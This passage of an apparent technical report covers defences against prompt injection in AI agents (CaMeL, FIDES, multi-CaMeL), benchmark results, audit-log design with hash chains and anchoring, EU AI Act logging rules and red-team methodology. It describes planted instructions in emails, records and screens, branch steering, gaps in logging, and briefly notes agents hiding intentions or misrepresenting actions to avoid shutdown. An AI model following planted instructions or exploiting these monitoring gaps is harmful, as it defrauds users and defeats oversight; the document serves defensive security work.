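Costa and colleagues report that, with policy checks on, FIDES completed about 50% of tasks on average and a basic agent about 42%, a lead of 8 percentage points. The basic agent averaged about 84% without checks, so using FIDES with checks instead lowered task completion by 34 points. With a stronger model, OpenAI's o1, FIDES's lead with checks on grew to 16 points, and with checks off it came within 6.3 points of the basic agent.

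Without the policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against the basic agent and 21 against FIDES, because nothing stopped the model from opening a variable and following the instructions inside. With the checks, the benchmark counted three successful attacks against FIDES, but Costa and colleagues inspected them and concluded that none was a real breach.

Banking is the closest match to the invoice assistant. Many of its tasks require the agent to read a file, such as a bill, and follow the instructions in it. Reading the file makes the context untrusted, so the policy blocks the payment. This is the intended behaviour, but a user would still experience it as a failure. A company could recover some of these tasks with narrow endorsement rules like the one for order numbers.

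The zero attack success rates on AgentDojo are weaker evidence than they look. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it, which gives a clear baseline, but a company can't know in advance which fields its attackers will use. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that no AgentDojo attacks succeeded when a language model simply removed suspicious text from tool results, while 74.1% of ordinary tasks were still completed. They conclude that the benchmark's attacks are too weak. The better argument for CaMeL and FIDES is that their protection follows from their design, as long as their assumptions hold.

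### Passing data between agents

In the earlier delegation example, a sub-agent could pass planted instructions to the assistant in its report. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that this kind of gap remains even when every agent runs CaMeL. They built a three-agent system and asked it to send a colleague a summary of some job applications. A database record contained a planted instruction. The agent that read the database and the agent in charge both treated the record as untrusted data. But the agent in charge then put the summary into its request to the third agent, which sends messages. The third agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its planner read the planted instruction and added an email to an outsider.

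The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each request between agents into an instruction that the receiving planner reads and a set of variables that it doesn't. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. The variables keep their labels, so the receiving agent can apply the same policies.

Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted AgentDojo for several agents and ran 949 attacked scenarios on each of five models. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded with no defence, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and none with multi-CaMeL. With no defence, no attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5, but 36.1% succeeded against GPT-4.1. The researchers warn that GPT-5.5's result may reflect the benchmark's attacks more than the model's resistance.

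The tests used 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench, in which one agent delegates professional work to four specialists. Running CaMeL in each agent reduced task completion by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL reduced it by a further 3.2 points on average and by less than one point for those two. Models that plan better therefore seem to lose less under this design, though a 13-point drop is still large for a company that needs the tasks done.

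Other 2026 systems extend the tracking across requests and tasks. *SPA* (2026) applies plan-first flow control to agents that keep data from one request to the next, and includes a version of AgentDojo in which later requests reuse earlier results. GAAP, described in Zhou and Zhang's survey, records what an agent has disclosed across tasks. This matters because an assistant might reveal details in separate tasks that are harmless alone but together expose a supplier's prices.

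### What the guarantees cover and assume

CaMeL guarantees that text the agent reads cannot add steps to the plan, and that every tool call obeys the policies on its arguments. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested only the first guarantee, with no data policies enabled. Without these policies, an attacker could not add a payment but might still change the payee of a planned one.

Costa and colleagues prove that label tracking can enforce explicit secrecy, which means that for any given sequence of steps, changing the confidential data would not change anything outsiders can observe. The property does not cover what outsiders learn from the choice of steps. If an agent sends suppliers a payment date only when the company's bank balance is healthy, a supplier who receives no email learns something about the balance. The timing and length of messages can also give information away. A stricter property,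 non-interference, would cover the choice of steps. Costa and colleagues reject it as impractical because the agent could do almost nothing public after reading anything confidential.

The guarantees also don't ensure that the data is accurate. A planted instruction could lead the quarantined model to return the wrong order number or an empty summary. If the policy allows untrusted text in a message to the clerk, the clerk could receive a false summary of an email.

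All of this depends on correct labels. Costa and colleagues suggest taking an email's permitted readers from its address lines, though someone may have shared it more widely. A company that trusts all mail from its suppliers' known addresses would mislabel a message from a hijacked mailbox. Costa and colleagues also mention upgrading a document to trusted after a classifier finds no attack in it as an option, but the guarantee would then be no stronger than the classifier. They treat tool descriptions as trusted too, so their guarantee does not cover a tool whose description an attacker has altered.

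The release rules must also be correct. If the company's rule endorsed any account number with the right number of digits, a fraudster's account number would qualify, and the software would apply that faulty rule every time.

### Plans that have to change

CaMeL also assumes that the user's request contains enough information to write the plan. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentDyn* that this holds for most of AgentDojo, where only 6 of the 97 tasks require the agent to revise its plan after reading something. They built a benchmark of 60 shopping, GitHub and everyday tasks. In every task, the agent has to replan and meets a useful third-party instruction, such as a checkout page that asks it to log in first.

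CaMeL completed none of the 60 tasks with any of the four models in the main comparison. Without a defence, three of those models completed between 52% and 60% of the tasks, and the fourth completed 10%. No attack succeeded against CaMeL, but the same would be true of an agent that did nothing. Progent, which can update its rules as it runs, completed between 3% and 25%.

Li, Wen and colleagues chose tasks that a fixed plan cannot handle, so CaMeL's zero shows what kind of work to keep away from it but does not predict how it would do on a typical workload. A fixed plan suits "Pay the latest invoice if it matches an open order" but not "Sort out whatever the suppliers have written about", because the suppliers' emails determine what needs doing. Even a stronger planning model cannot anticipate instructions it isn't allowed to read. FIDES can handle more of this work by asking narrow questions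 about the hidden text, but it still has to choose the right questions.

CaMeL and FIDES are also a poor fit for agents that operate a computer by mouse and keyboard. Both systems need tools whose calls have a clear meaning, as Christodorescu and colleagues note, and a mouse click has none on its own. The planner can't look at the screen to find out what a click would do, because the screen may contain an attacker's text.

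In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) got around part of this problem by having the planner prepare for many possible screens in advance. At each point, a separate vision model describes the screen, and the plan checks the description against an expected condition before acting. The plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 and 4 on AgentDojo, and roughly half of each plan consisted of fallback steps that never ran.

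They report keeping up to 57% of a leading model's performance on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary desktop tasks, counting a task as complete if any of five attempts worked. On the first attempt, the figure was 28%. CaMeL used 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended agent, while a version of FIDES used 29.6 times as many because it resent the full history to the planner at every step.

An attacker still could not add actions to these plans, but could influence which branch ran. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. Misleading content on a page causes the vision model to misreport what is on the screen, and the agent follows a legitimate branch to a harmful result, such as opening a malicious website. The researchers tried checking the vision model's report against the page's underlying code and against a second model's output, but attacks got past both checks. Web requests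 show some of what a browser agent's clicks do, so rules on those requests, as in ceLLMate, can help control the agent. Foerster and colleagues note that desktop programs have no equivalent layer to monitor.

### Simpler checks on the way out

A company that cannot rebuild its agent around labels can still restrict where the agent sends data. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison warns about agents that combine private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. The invoice assistant needs all three, but its external communication can be very limited.

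The most effective simple measure is a list of approved recipients. If the mail tool sends only to addresses on the supplier records, a planted instruction cannot make the agent email bank details to a stranger. The list also has to cover less obvious ways for data to leave. A web search sends its query to an outside company, and a link in a message can carry data to whoever runs the site. One of Costa and colleagues' policies lets an agent that has read untrusted text send Slack messages only if they contain no web addresses. A list of addresses still would not stop the agent from sending the wrong data to an approved recipient, such as supplier A's prices to supplier B.

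Output validation limits what a message can contain. The assistant's confirmations could follow a template containing only an order number, an amount and a payment date, and software could check each field against the company's records before the message goes out. This would keep another supplier's prices out of the message. Adding a free-text "comments" field would remove most of that protection.

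The same approach works between parts of an agent. Willison describes a design in which a separate sub-agent reads each file and may return only true or false to indicate whether the file is relevant. An instruction planted in one file can change only the answer for that file.

When the agent has to write freely, a second model can edit what it sends. Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested a filter that receives the user's task and the proposed tool call, then removes any private information the task doesn't need. On AgentDojo, the filter reduced the share of successful attacks from 57.7% to 18.2%. It also reduced ordinary task completion from 83.0% to 70.0%, because it sometimes removed details the tool required. The filter relies on a language model's judgement, so these figures are not a guarantee.

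The established commercial approach is data-loss prevention software, which scans outgoing messages and files for sensitive material, usually by looking for card numbers and similar patterns, listed keywords, or passages that match a protected document. It is good at catching an employee who attaches the wrong spreadsheet, and would catch an agent that pasted a supplier's bank details into an email.

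Filters that match specific text are much less reliable with agents, because language models routinely rephrase information. Suppose supplier A charges £14.20 a unit and supplier B charges £15.80. While drafting a reply to supplier B, an assistant writes that "another supplier charges about a tenth less". B knows its own price, so it can work out A's almost exactly, yet the sentence contains no figure, name or phrase from the price list. This can happen without an attacker, since the assistant may just be trying to negotiate. Broader matching rules would catch more of these sentences, but also many harmless ones about prices.

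Label tracking would block that email however the assistant phrased it, because the draft depends on A's price list. It would also block a reply about delivery times written with the price list in the assistant's context, since the software can't determine which parts of the context the model used. Costa and colleagues cite a method by Siddiqui and colleagues that finds the parts of the context that influenced an answer and regenerates the answer from those alone, which can justify a less restrictive label. Keeping the data out of the context is often easier. AirGapAgent, another system in Zhou and Zhang's survey, does this by limiting the private data it supplies to a conversation. The invoice assistant could start with an empty context for each supplier, so that A's prices are not in its context when it writes to B.

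## Audit trails: what they record and what they can prove

If supplier A's prices reach supplier B anyway, the company will want to know which documents the assistant had read before it wrote the email, who set the task, and which check let the email through. An audit trail is a time-ordered record that lets someone reconstruct an agent's actions and the authority for them. Ordinary software logs often lack this information because developers keep them mainly to find faults. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, point out that the usual tools for tracing agents are designed for an honest operator who both produces and reads the log. Such a log is adequate for debugging but is weak evidence in a dispute with the operator.

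### The record of one denied payment

A useful record of a tool call identifies the person and the agent, describes how authority passed between them, and states the task. It also includes the call's arguments, the policy decision, any human approval, the result and a link to the preceding record. The record of the payment that the enforcement point refused at 09:08 might look like this:

| Field | Entry | Where the value comes from |
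|---|---|---|
| Record and time | 47, at 09:08:14 | Logging software |
| Trace identifier | 5f20 | Software that started the task |
| Person | Clerk 114 | Access token |
| Agent | Invoice assistant, version 3.2 | Access token |
| Delegation chain | Clerk 114 → invoice assistant, grant 208, valid 09:00 to 09:15 | Authorisation server |
| Task | "Deal with the invoices that came in overnight" | The clerk |
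| Tool and arguments | Prepare payment: supplier B, £1,200, account ending 417 | The model |
| Read beforehand | Email 31 (untrusted), supplier B's record (trusted) | Software running the agent loop |
| Policy decision | Denied: account does not match supplier record (rule 4, policy version 12) | Enforcement point |
| Human approval | None requested | Enforcement point |
| Result | Error message to the model; no payment prepared | Enforcement point |
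| Preceding record | Fingerprint of record 46 | Logging software |

The model supplied only the tool name and arguments. Goli (2026) argues in *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer* that a policy layer should make and record each authorisation decision, so that the evidence does not depend on the model's own reasoning. The policy version is worth keeping because an investigator six months later needs to know which rule applied at the time of the decision, and that rule may no longer be in force.

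Bindschaedler and colleagues use separate fields for the action the model proposed, the command that ran and the change it made. These can differ, for instance if a payment tool fills in a missing date. They also record fingerprints of the agent's code and its tools, which would show if someone had replaced the PDF converter since the company reviewed it. For approvals, they recommend a signature that ties the approver to the specific action, along with the wording the approver saw. Without the signature, any program with access to the log could have written "approved by the finance director".

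People can also use records of refused calls to challenge a decision. In an example from Surapani and colleagues, a user asks a calendar assistant to summarise the week's meetings. One invitation contains an instruction to send the user's salary details to an outside address. The enforcement point denies both the salary lookup and the email, and records the rule it applied and the untrusted source behind the request. The user can then read a plain version of the record and confirm the denial, approve the action once or narrow the agent's permissions.

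*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a standard record with eleven required fields, including the agent's identity and version, the type of action and its outcome. None of them identifies the person the agent is working for, so a company could follow the format exactly and still be unable to tell which clerk had set the task. Surapani and colleagues call this an attribution gap, and cite a survey in which only 28% of organisations could trace agent actions to a human sponsor across all their systems.

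### Joining records across agents and companies

A single run of the invoice assistant can leave records in the assistant's log, the search agent's log, the payment system and the bank. A trace identifier joins them. Software generates a random identifier when the clerk starts the task, and every program passes it on with its requests and writes it in its own log. Each step also has its own identifier and stores that of the step that caused it, so an investigator can rebuild the sequence as a tree:

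```
trace 5f20
  46  invoice assistant: read email 31
    47  invoice assistant: prepare payment (denied)
    48  invoice assistant: start search agent
      1  search agent: search old correspondence
```

Timestamps alone would be less reliable, because the clocks on two machines may differ by a second and calls that run at the same time can finish in any order. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore tag simultaneous calls so that nobody mistakes the order in which the software recorded them for cause and effect. Sharif's format gives each parallel branch its own session and requires the parent session to record which branches it started.

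A trace identifier is only a label, and any program can copy it onto unrelated work. This weakness matters more when the records belong to different companies. Suppose a supplier's agent asks the invoice assistant to pay early, and the supplier later denies it. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' design, the assistant's record includes the fingerprint of the request as it appears in the supplier's own log, and a signed statement of what the supplier's agent was authorized to request. If the supplier produces a different request, its fingerprint will not match the one in the assistant's record.

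The company still needs the supplier to hand over the original. Surapani and colleagues considered a workflow in which one organisation's agent passes work to another's, and the two organisations share no identity provider, policy vocabulary or log store. They found no documented implementation that could carry the human's authority from one organisation to the other or connect their logs. Sharing logs also exposes personal and commercial information that the other company has no reason to see.

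### Hash chains

A log that joins up properly can still be false if someone has edited it. Hash chaining makes edits detectable. A hash function turns any input into a short fingerprint. The same input always produces the same fingerprint, and a slightly different input produces an unrelated one. In a chain, the fingerprint of each record also depends on the fingerprint before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), record(i))

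Real systems usually use a function called SHA-256, which is too long to work through by hand. A toy version adds the previous fingerprint to the payment amount, multiplies the sum by 37 and keeps the last four digits. Starting from zero, a payment of £1,840 gives 37 × 1,840 = 68,080, so the first fingerprint is 8080. The next payment, £1,912, gives 37 × (8,080 + 1,912) = 369,704, so the second is 9704.

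Suppose an employee later changes the second payment from £1,912 to £192:

| Record | Amount | Fingerprint in the log | Fingerprint recomputed after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £1,840 | 8080 | 8080 |
| 2 | £1,912, changed to £192 | 9704 | 6064 |
| 3 | £655 | 3283 | 8603 |
| 4 | £1,203 | 5982 | 2822 |

An auditor who recomputes the chain finds that record 2 should have the fingerprint 6064, but the log contains 9704. If the employee replaces 9704 with 6064, record 2 passes, but record 3 no longer matches. Correcting record 3 moves the mismatch to record 4.

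The toy function would be useless in practice because changing £1,912 to £11,912 leaves the fingerprint at 9704. With SHA-256, nobody knows how to find two inputs that have the same fingerprint.

The method also requires everyone to hash exactly the same bytes. If two programs put a record's fields in a different order, or one writes an amount as 1200 and the other as 1200.0, an unaltered log would fail the check. Sharif's format prescribes one way of writing each record in JSON, a common text format. Bindschaedler and colleagues use a binary format instead because they consider JSON's handling of numbers and characters a source of such errors.

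### When someone controls the whole log

The employee in the example could replace all three later fingerprints with 6064, 8603 and 2822. The log would then pass every check, because computing the chain requires no secret. The auditor can detect the change only with something the employee could not alter, such as a note from the previous evening that the latest fingerprint was 5982.

If the logging software signs each record with a private key, someone who can edit the log but lacks the key cannot produce a valid signature for an altered record. Sharif's format makes signatures optional and has the agent sign with its own key, which gives little protection if an attacker takes over the machine that holds the key. Signatures also do not reveal that someone has removed the last few records, since the remaining ones are still valid.

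Separate storage is a simple answer to both problems. The software sends each record straight to a system that accepts new entries but does not let the agent or its administrators change old ones. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends running agents without write access to logs, and holding any request to delete logs until a person reviews it. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain with write-once storage sufficient for internal audits, but an outsider still has to trust whoever runs the storage.

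With outside anchoring, the company regularly deposits a fingerprint of its log with someone else. This could be a timestamping service, a public append-only list known as a transparency log, or a blockchain. Agent Flight Recorder uses a blockchain, in four steps:

1. The software collects a batch of records, for example 100.
2. It hashes their fingerprints in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one fingerprint remains. This structure is a Merkle tree, and the last fingerprint is its root, M(t).
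3. It links the batch to the one before by computing R(t) = H(M(t), R(t−1)).
4. It publishes R(t), which is 32 bytes long, together with a pointer to the previous one. The records themselves stay private.

To prove that a record belongs to a batch of 100, the company has to disclose only that record's fingerprint and about seven others from the tree. If it also discloses the record's contents, anyone can check that they match the fingerprint.

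Anchoring also exposes a company that keeps two internally consistent versions of its log and shows one to its auditor and the other to a supplier. Bindschaedler and colleagues created ten such forks, and only the anchored version of their system detected them. They also edited, deleted and reordered records at ten positions in a log of 10,000 records. The hash chain alone missed changes to the last record, because no later record contained its fingerprint, but the Merkle trees detected them. The full system caught every change without false alarms. These results mostly confirm that the software implements the cryptography correctly, since the detection follows from the design.

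A blockchain makes more sense for agents that deal with strangers than for a company and its regular suppliers. The argument for using one is that the parties do not have to agree in advance whom to trust, but a company and its suppliers already have contracts and could more simply name a timestamping service in them. Bindschaedler and colleagues ran no experiments comparing their system with the alternatives.

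### What stays exposed between anchors, and what anchoring costs

Suppose the company anchors its log at 09:05 and 09:10, and an attacker takes over the logging machine at 09:09. Unless copies have already been sent elsewhere, the attacker can rewrite every record made since 09:05. The attacker can also invent records from 09:09 onwards, and the 09:10 anchor will preserve them. Anchoring more often reduces how much genuine history the attacker can rewrite but does not prevent false records after the takeover. Bindschaedler and colleagues take this limit from Schneier and Kelsey's 1999 work.

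The table gives the cost of anchoring 100,000 records on Ethereum, a public blockchain, and on a cheaper network built on top of it. These costs come from measurements on a test network, converted to dollars using assumed prices. The exposed period assumes one record per second.

| Records per anchor | Exposed period | Cost on Ethereum | Cost on the cheaper network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
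| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | $689 | $0.23 |

Agents tend to work in bursts, so the time that records stay exposed before the next anchor varies. An invoice assistant with little to do might take all afternoon to produce 100 records, so it is sensible to anchor after a fixed time as well as after a fixed number of records. An operator with something to hide could also benefit from delaying an anchor, unless someone outside is watching for late ones.

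The logging itself takes little time or storage. In tests with 10,000 simulated tool calls, the full system took a median of 47.6 microseconds and 512 bytes per record, compared with 20.3 microseconds and 272 bytes for plain logging. The full system therefore adds about 27 microseconds, although the paper describes the total of about 48 as the added time. Roughly one record in a hundred took around 30 milliseconds because the software was preparing an anchor, which it could do in the background. Bindschaedler and colleagues also replayed 38 events from real runs of a coding agent, and the full system added about 14 microseconds. These delays are negligible compared with a tool call that goes over a network.

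### Four properties of a log

An intact log can still mislead. It helps to separate four properties:

- **Integrity:** the records have not changed since the software wrote them.
- **Completeness:** the log includes every action that matters.
- **Truthfulness:** the entries correctly describe what happened and why.
- **Usefulness:** someone can find and understand the relevant entries in time to act on them.

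A hash chain is evidence only that a log has not been altered, and only if the chain relies on a fingerprint or key kept out of reach of anyone who might alter the log.

### Actions that never reach the log

Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals. If an action bypasses the software that intercepts tool calls, the system does not record it. With the tampered PDF converter, for example, the log would show only that the assistant had converted an invoice. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that tools may work outside an agent system's monitoring boundary, and that a compromised agent could use those tools to take data out unnoticed.

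Numbering the records doesn't reveal actions that never reached the logging software, because they leave no gap in the numbers. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the interception software on hardware that lets outsiders verify which code it is running. This would make it harder for an operator to switch off logging, but they have not built it, and some ways to bypass the logging would remain.

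It is easier to compare the log with records that someone else keeps. The bank's statement lists every payment, so it reveals any that are missing from the assistant's log. The same method works for email if the mail server keeps its own log. It works less well for file reads, because many systems do not record who has opened a file.

### Accurate records of misused authority

If the company had never required payee accounts to match its supplier records, the 09:08 payment would have gone through. Its record would show the right clerk, a valid grant and a decision to allow it. Every field would be accurate, even though the company had prepared a payment to a fraudster. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's procurement scenario has the same problem, because the attacker's actions appear under a trusted agent's name.

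The list of what the assistant had read is the most useful evidence in such a record, since it shows that an untrusted email came just before the payment. But it doesn't establish that the email caused the payment. If the assistant had read twelve emails, the investigator has twelve possible causes to check. Surapani and colleagues describe a system called PCAS that records how each step depends on earlier ones while the agent is running, which can narrow the search. They note that these dependency graphs grow large and become slow to query.

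Signatures do not prove intent either. Surapani and colleagues distinguish proving that the holder of a key signed something, which is routine, from proving that a person understood and intended the result, which is an open problem. The clerk's signature on a request to deal with the overnight invoices does not show that the clerk wanted to pay a particular account. More cryptography would not help, because a language model chose the steps between the request and the payment. For consequential actions, the company can ask the clerk to approve the specific payment.

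An investigator cannot assume that the model's own explanation describes what led to the call. The assistant might have written that it was using the new account "because the supplier confirmed the change", but the model generates that sentence in the same way as its other output. The Australian Cyber Security Centre notes that some AI systems have provided false information or hidden their intentions, and that an agent may misrepresent its actions to avoid being shut down.

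Published advice differs on whether to log such reasoning. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends monitoring it and flagging cases where an agent's behaviour does not match its stated intentions. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave it out because its form varies between models, it raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and some model providers may forbid customers to log it. Sharif's format allows only a fingerprint of the reasoning, which can prove what the model wrote but not whether that was the real reason for the action. If a company can lawfully keep the reasoning, it is useful as a lead, provided the log labels it as the model's statement. But findings about what happened should rest on the tool calls, the inputs and the policy decisions.

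### Volume and search

Agent logs grow quickly if they save the full prompt at every step, because the agent loop sends the whole prompt back to the model each time. If a task takes 200 steps and each adds 2 kilobytes of text, the new text totals 400 kilobytes, but a log of the full prompts takes up about 40 megabytes, nearly all of it repetition. Saving only the new text at each step avoids this, as long as the log also records when the software shortens or summarises the context.

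The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that repetitive, loosely structured logs make it hard to find the entries that matter. Bindschaedler and colleagues planted failures in simulated logs and tried to investigate them. In one scenario, a keyword search for the relevant guardrail check returned 79 entries, of which one was correct. A search on structured fields returned only the correct one. A keyword search to find out whether another agent had delegated a harmful action returned 13 entries, again with one correct. The researchers planted the failures and wrote the queries themselves, and compared their system with plain text logs rather than with a mature commercial product. The results are good evidence for structured fields, but they do not show how much time an investigator would save in practice.

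A company does not need to log every action in the same detail. Surapani and colleagues suggest full provenance for high-risk actions and summaries for the rest, and Goli would hold agents that move money or change records to a higher standard than those that summarise public documents. For the invoice assistant, the company could keep the full context behind every payment request and only a short entry for each routine supplier lookup. The risk is that an attack may begin with a lookup that seemed routine.

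### Personal data in the log

A detailed log contains emails, bank details and the names of staff, which makes the log itself a target. Sharif's format forbids raw inputs and outputs and stores their hashes instead. Hashing protects long documents well but is weaker for short values. A UK bank account number has eight digits, so a laptop can hash all 100 million possibilities in minutes and find the one that matches. An investigator also cannot read an email from its hash, so companies that want to know what it said have to keep the original in a separate store with its own access controls.

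Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each record's contents with a different key and store them apart from the chain. An auditor who needs three records out of a thousand receives three keys. The software derives every record's key from a single batch key, so anyone who obtains the batch key, for example through a court order, can read the whole batch.

EU data protection law gives people a right to have their personal data erased in some circumstances, which is awkward for a chain meant to expose missing records. Sharif's solution is to replace the deleted record with a "tombstone", which records the deletion and the reason for it, and keeps the original's fingerprint so that the chain can still be checked. But a dishonest administrator could use a tombstone to remove an incriminating record and give privacy as the reason. A company that uses tombstones should therefore require a second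 person to approve each one.

If a record's contents are encrypted, the company can destroy the record's key and leave the chain unchanged. It must also destroy or replace the batch key, or the software could derive the record's key again. Bindschaedler and colleagues do not claim that this always satisfies data protection law, because the remaining metadata may identify someone.

### What EU law requires

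Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after it goes on the market, and monitor its operation. Article 19 requires providers, the companies that develop such systems or sell them under their own name, to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. Article 26 puts the same duty on deployers, the organisations that use the systems, and also requires them to monitor how the systems operate.

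These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July, amended the Act, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary, sets out the new timetable. The high-risk rules, including all three articles, now apply from these dates:

| Type of high-risk system | Start date |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems in listed fields, such as employment, education and access to essential services | 2 December 2027 |
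| Systems embedded in products that other EU laws regulate | 2 August 2028 |

Older guidance often gives 2 August 2026, which was the date for most high-risk systems before the amendment.

The invoice assistant would probably fall outside these rules, since paying suppliers is not one of the listed fields. An agent that screens job applicants could fall within them. Surapani and colleagues note that a system in a listed field may still be exempt if it does only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and does not materially influence decisions, but that a system that profiles people is never exempt.

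The EU AI Act sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, such as face recognition in public places. Their logs must record the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match and the identity of the people who verified the result. Article 12 does not mention hash chains or delegation, so a company could comply with it and still have a log that its own administrators can rewrite.

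### Unfinished technical standards

Harmonised standards are meant to fill in such details. A company that follows one is legally presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the lack of standards was one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. By October 2026, only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems had appeared, and it covers quality management, not logging.

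The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has been working on ISO/IEC 24970, a standard for AI system logging. A developer's post, *EU AI Act Article 12 takes effect August 2* (2026), reported that no ISO standard on the subject was final as of May. Even a finished ISO standard would give companies the presumption of compliance only after the EU published it as a harmonised standard.

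Sharif's format is an individual draft, despite the phrase "A Standard Logging Format" in its title. It was submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force in March 2026, and no working group had adopted it. Anyone can submit such a draft, and each version expires after six months, in this case on 29 September. The draft is also unreliable on the law, because it gives the old August 2026 start date and attributes the six-month retention period to Article 12 instead of Articles 19 and 26. Developers can still use its record structure, but they should add a field for the person who set the task.

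## Red-team exercises and what their numbers mean

Logs help a company investigate an attack after it happens. A red-team exercise, an authorised test in which people or programs attack a system, can find weaknesses earlier. The main result is usually an attack success rate, which means little unless readers know what is being counted, such as attempts or scenarios. In one large competition, 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, but attackers succeeded at least once in 35% of the scenarios.

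### Planning a test of the invoice assistant

Testers need written permission before they start, because attacking a computer system without permission is a crime in many countries. The company can give permission for its own mailbox and payment system but not for a supplier's mail server, and it may need the agreement of whoever hosts the model. The permission should name the testers, the dates and a person who can stop the test.

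The scope sets out which parts of the system the testers may attack. For the invoice assistant, it might include incoming email, supplier records and the PDF converter, and exclude phone calls to staff. If every attack fails, that result still doesn't cover attacks by phone, which is easy to forget when the result is reported only as a percentage.

The company also has to decide how much to tell the testers. A fraudster may have only the invoice address, while a former employee may know the assistant's instructions and payment limits. Testers with inside knowledge waste less time and find more faults, so sharing it is usually better when the company wants to fix faults. However, their success rate is a poor estimate of how often a stranger would succeed.

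The test environment should be a copy of the real system, with the same permissions and filters so that the results apply to the real system, but with invented suppliers and accounts that cannot move money. Someone has to confirm that the copy is isolated. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which a misconfigured test connected Claude models to the open internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers a test in which internet access was deliberate and 9 of 43 runs affected real people or organisations.

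Before the first attack, the testers and the company should agree on a definition of success that software can check, such as "a payment to an account not on record reached the release queue." A vague definition, such as "the assistant behaved suspiciously," can lead to arguments afterwards.

After a repair, the testers need to repeat the attack several times, because a model can respond differently to the same text. If the attack used to work half the time, an ineffective repair would still pass a single retest half the time, but it would pass five in a row only about 3% of the time (0.5⁵ ≈ 0.031). The testers should also try variations, in case the repair blocks only the original wording, and run some genuine invoices to check that the assistant can still do its job.

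### Testing a model and testing a system

Suppose the testers send the invoice assistant 100 hostile emails. The model requests a fraudulent payment after six of them, and the enforcement point denies five of those requests because the account does not match the supplier's record. The attack success rate is 6% for the model and 1% for the system. The company needs the system's rate to estimate how often attacks would succeed, and the model's rate to see how heavily it depends on that one check.

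A system can also be less secure than its model. If the assistant runs with the finance director's payment limit, a clerk can exceed their own limit by asking it to make the payment. A test of whether the model resists planted instructions would not detect this.

Published figures mostly describe a model, sometimes with its developer's filters added. They cannot include a customer's permission rules, because every customer's are different.

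### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports on a three-week public competition run by the security company Gray Swan, with support from AI developers and the British government's AI Security Institute. The 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes. They made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 of the attempts succeeded.

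In 18 scenarios the agent acted through tool calls, in 15 it wrote or reviewed code, and in 8 it operated a computer by screen, mouse and keyboard. Each scenario began partway through a task, and the participant controlled a fixed part of something the agent was about to read, such as an email, a file or a web page. In one scenario, a user asked for a summary of urgent emails, and the participant had to get the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The organisers chose harmful actions that resembled the agent's ordinary work so that they would not look obviously out of place.

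Participants could experiment freely and see how the agent responded. When they thought an attack had worked, they submitted it to as many as two judges:

1. A program checked whether the agent had made the harmful tool call or the corresponding action on screen.
2. A language model read the transcript of the agent's turn, with the attacker's text removed, and scored the final reply from 0 to 10 on one to three criteria. The attack had to score above 7 on all of them.

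In 32 scenarios, an attack counted only if both judges, a program and a language model, passed it. Seven scenarios used only the program and two used only the language model. Dziemian and colleagues based the threshold of 7 on earlier competitions and did not tune it on the new data.

The language model always checked for concealment, which required that the agent's reply to the user give no sign of the planted instruction or the harmful action. Dziemian and colleagues argue that users tend to read only the final reply, because the record of tool calls is too long and complex to inspect. A company could still find an attack that passes this test by checking its audit logs automatically.

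The concealment rule also lowers the reported rates by excluding harmful actions that the assistant mentioned, even though a company that has paid a fraudster has lost the money either way. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most vulnerable model, carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only about 53% of those also met the second judge's criterion, giving the reported rate of 8.5%. For Claude Opus 4.5, only 24% of harmful actions met it, so the model carried out harmful actions about four times as often as its reported rate of 0.5% suggests.

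### What the participants knew

Before writing an attack, participants saw the whole conversation, knew exactly which action the agent had to take, and could see which tools it had used so far. A real fraudster would have to guess most of this or find it out first. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to a single attack message, and warn against treating the rates as real-world frequencies.

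The participants' extra knowledge makes the rates higher than an equally skilled outsider would achieve, but the rates are not an upper bound. A more skilled attacker could do better, and participants had only one message per attempt, while a fraudster can build up a story over several emails.

The competition tested models rather than deployed systems. Many of the tools were simulated, and the organisers asked developers to turn off any filters they normally run in front of their models. A harmful tool call counted once the agent made it, with no permission check to stop it.

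### Rates from 0.5% to 8.5%

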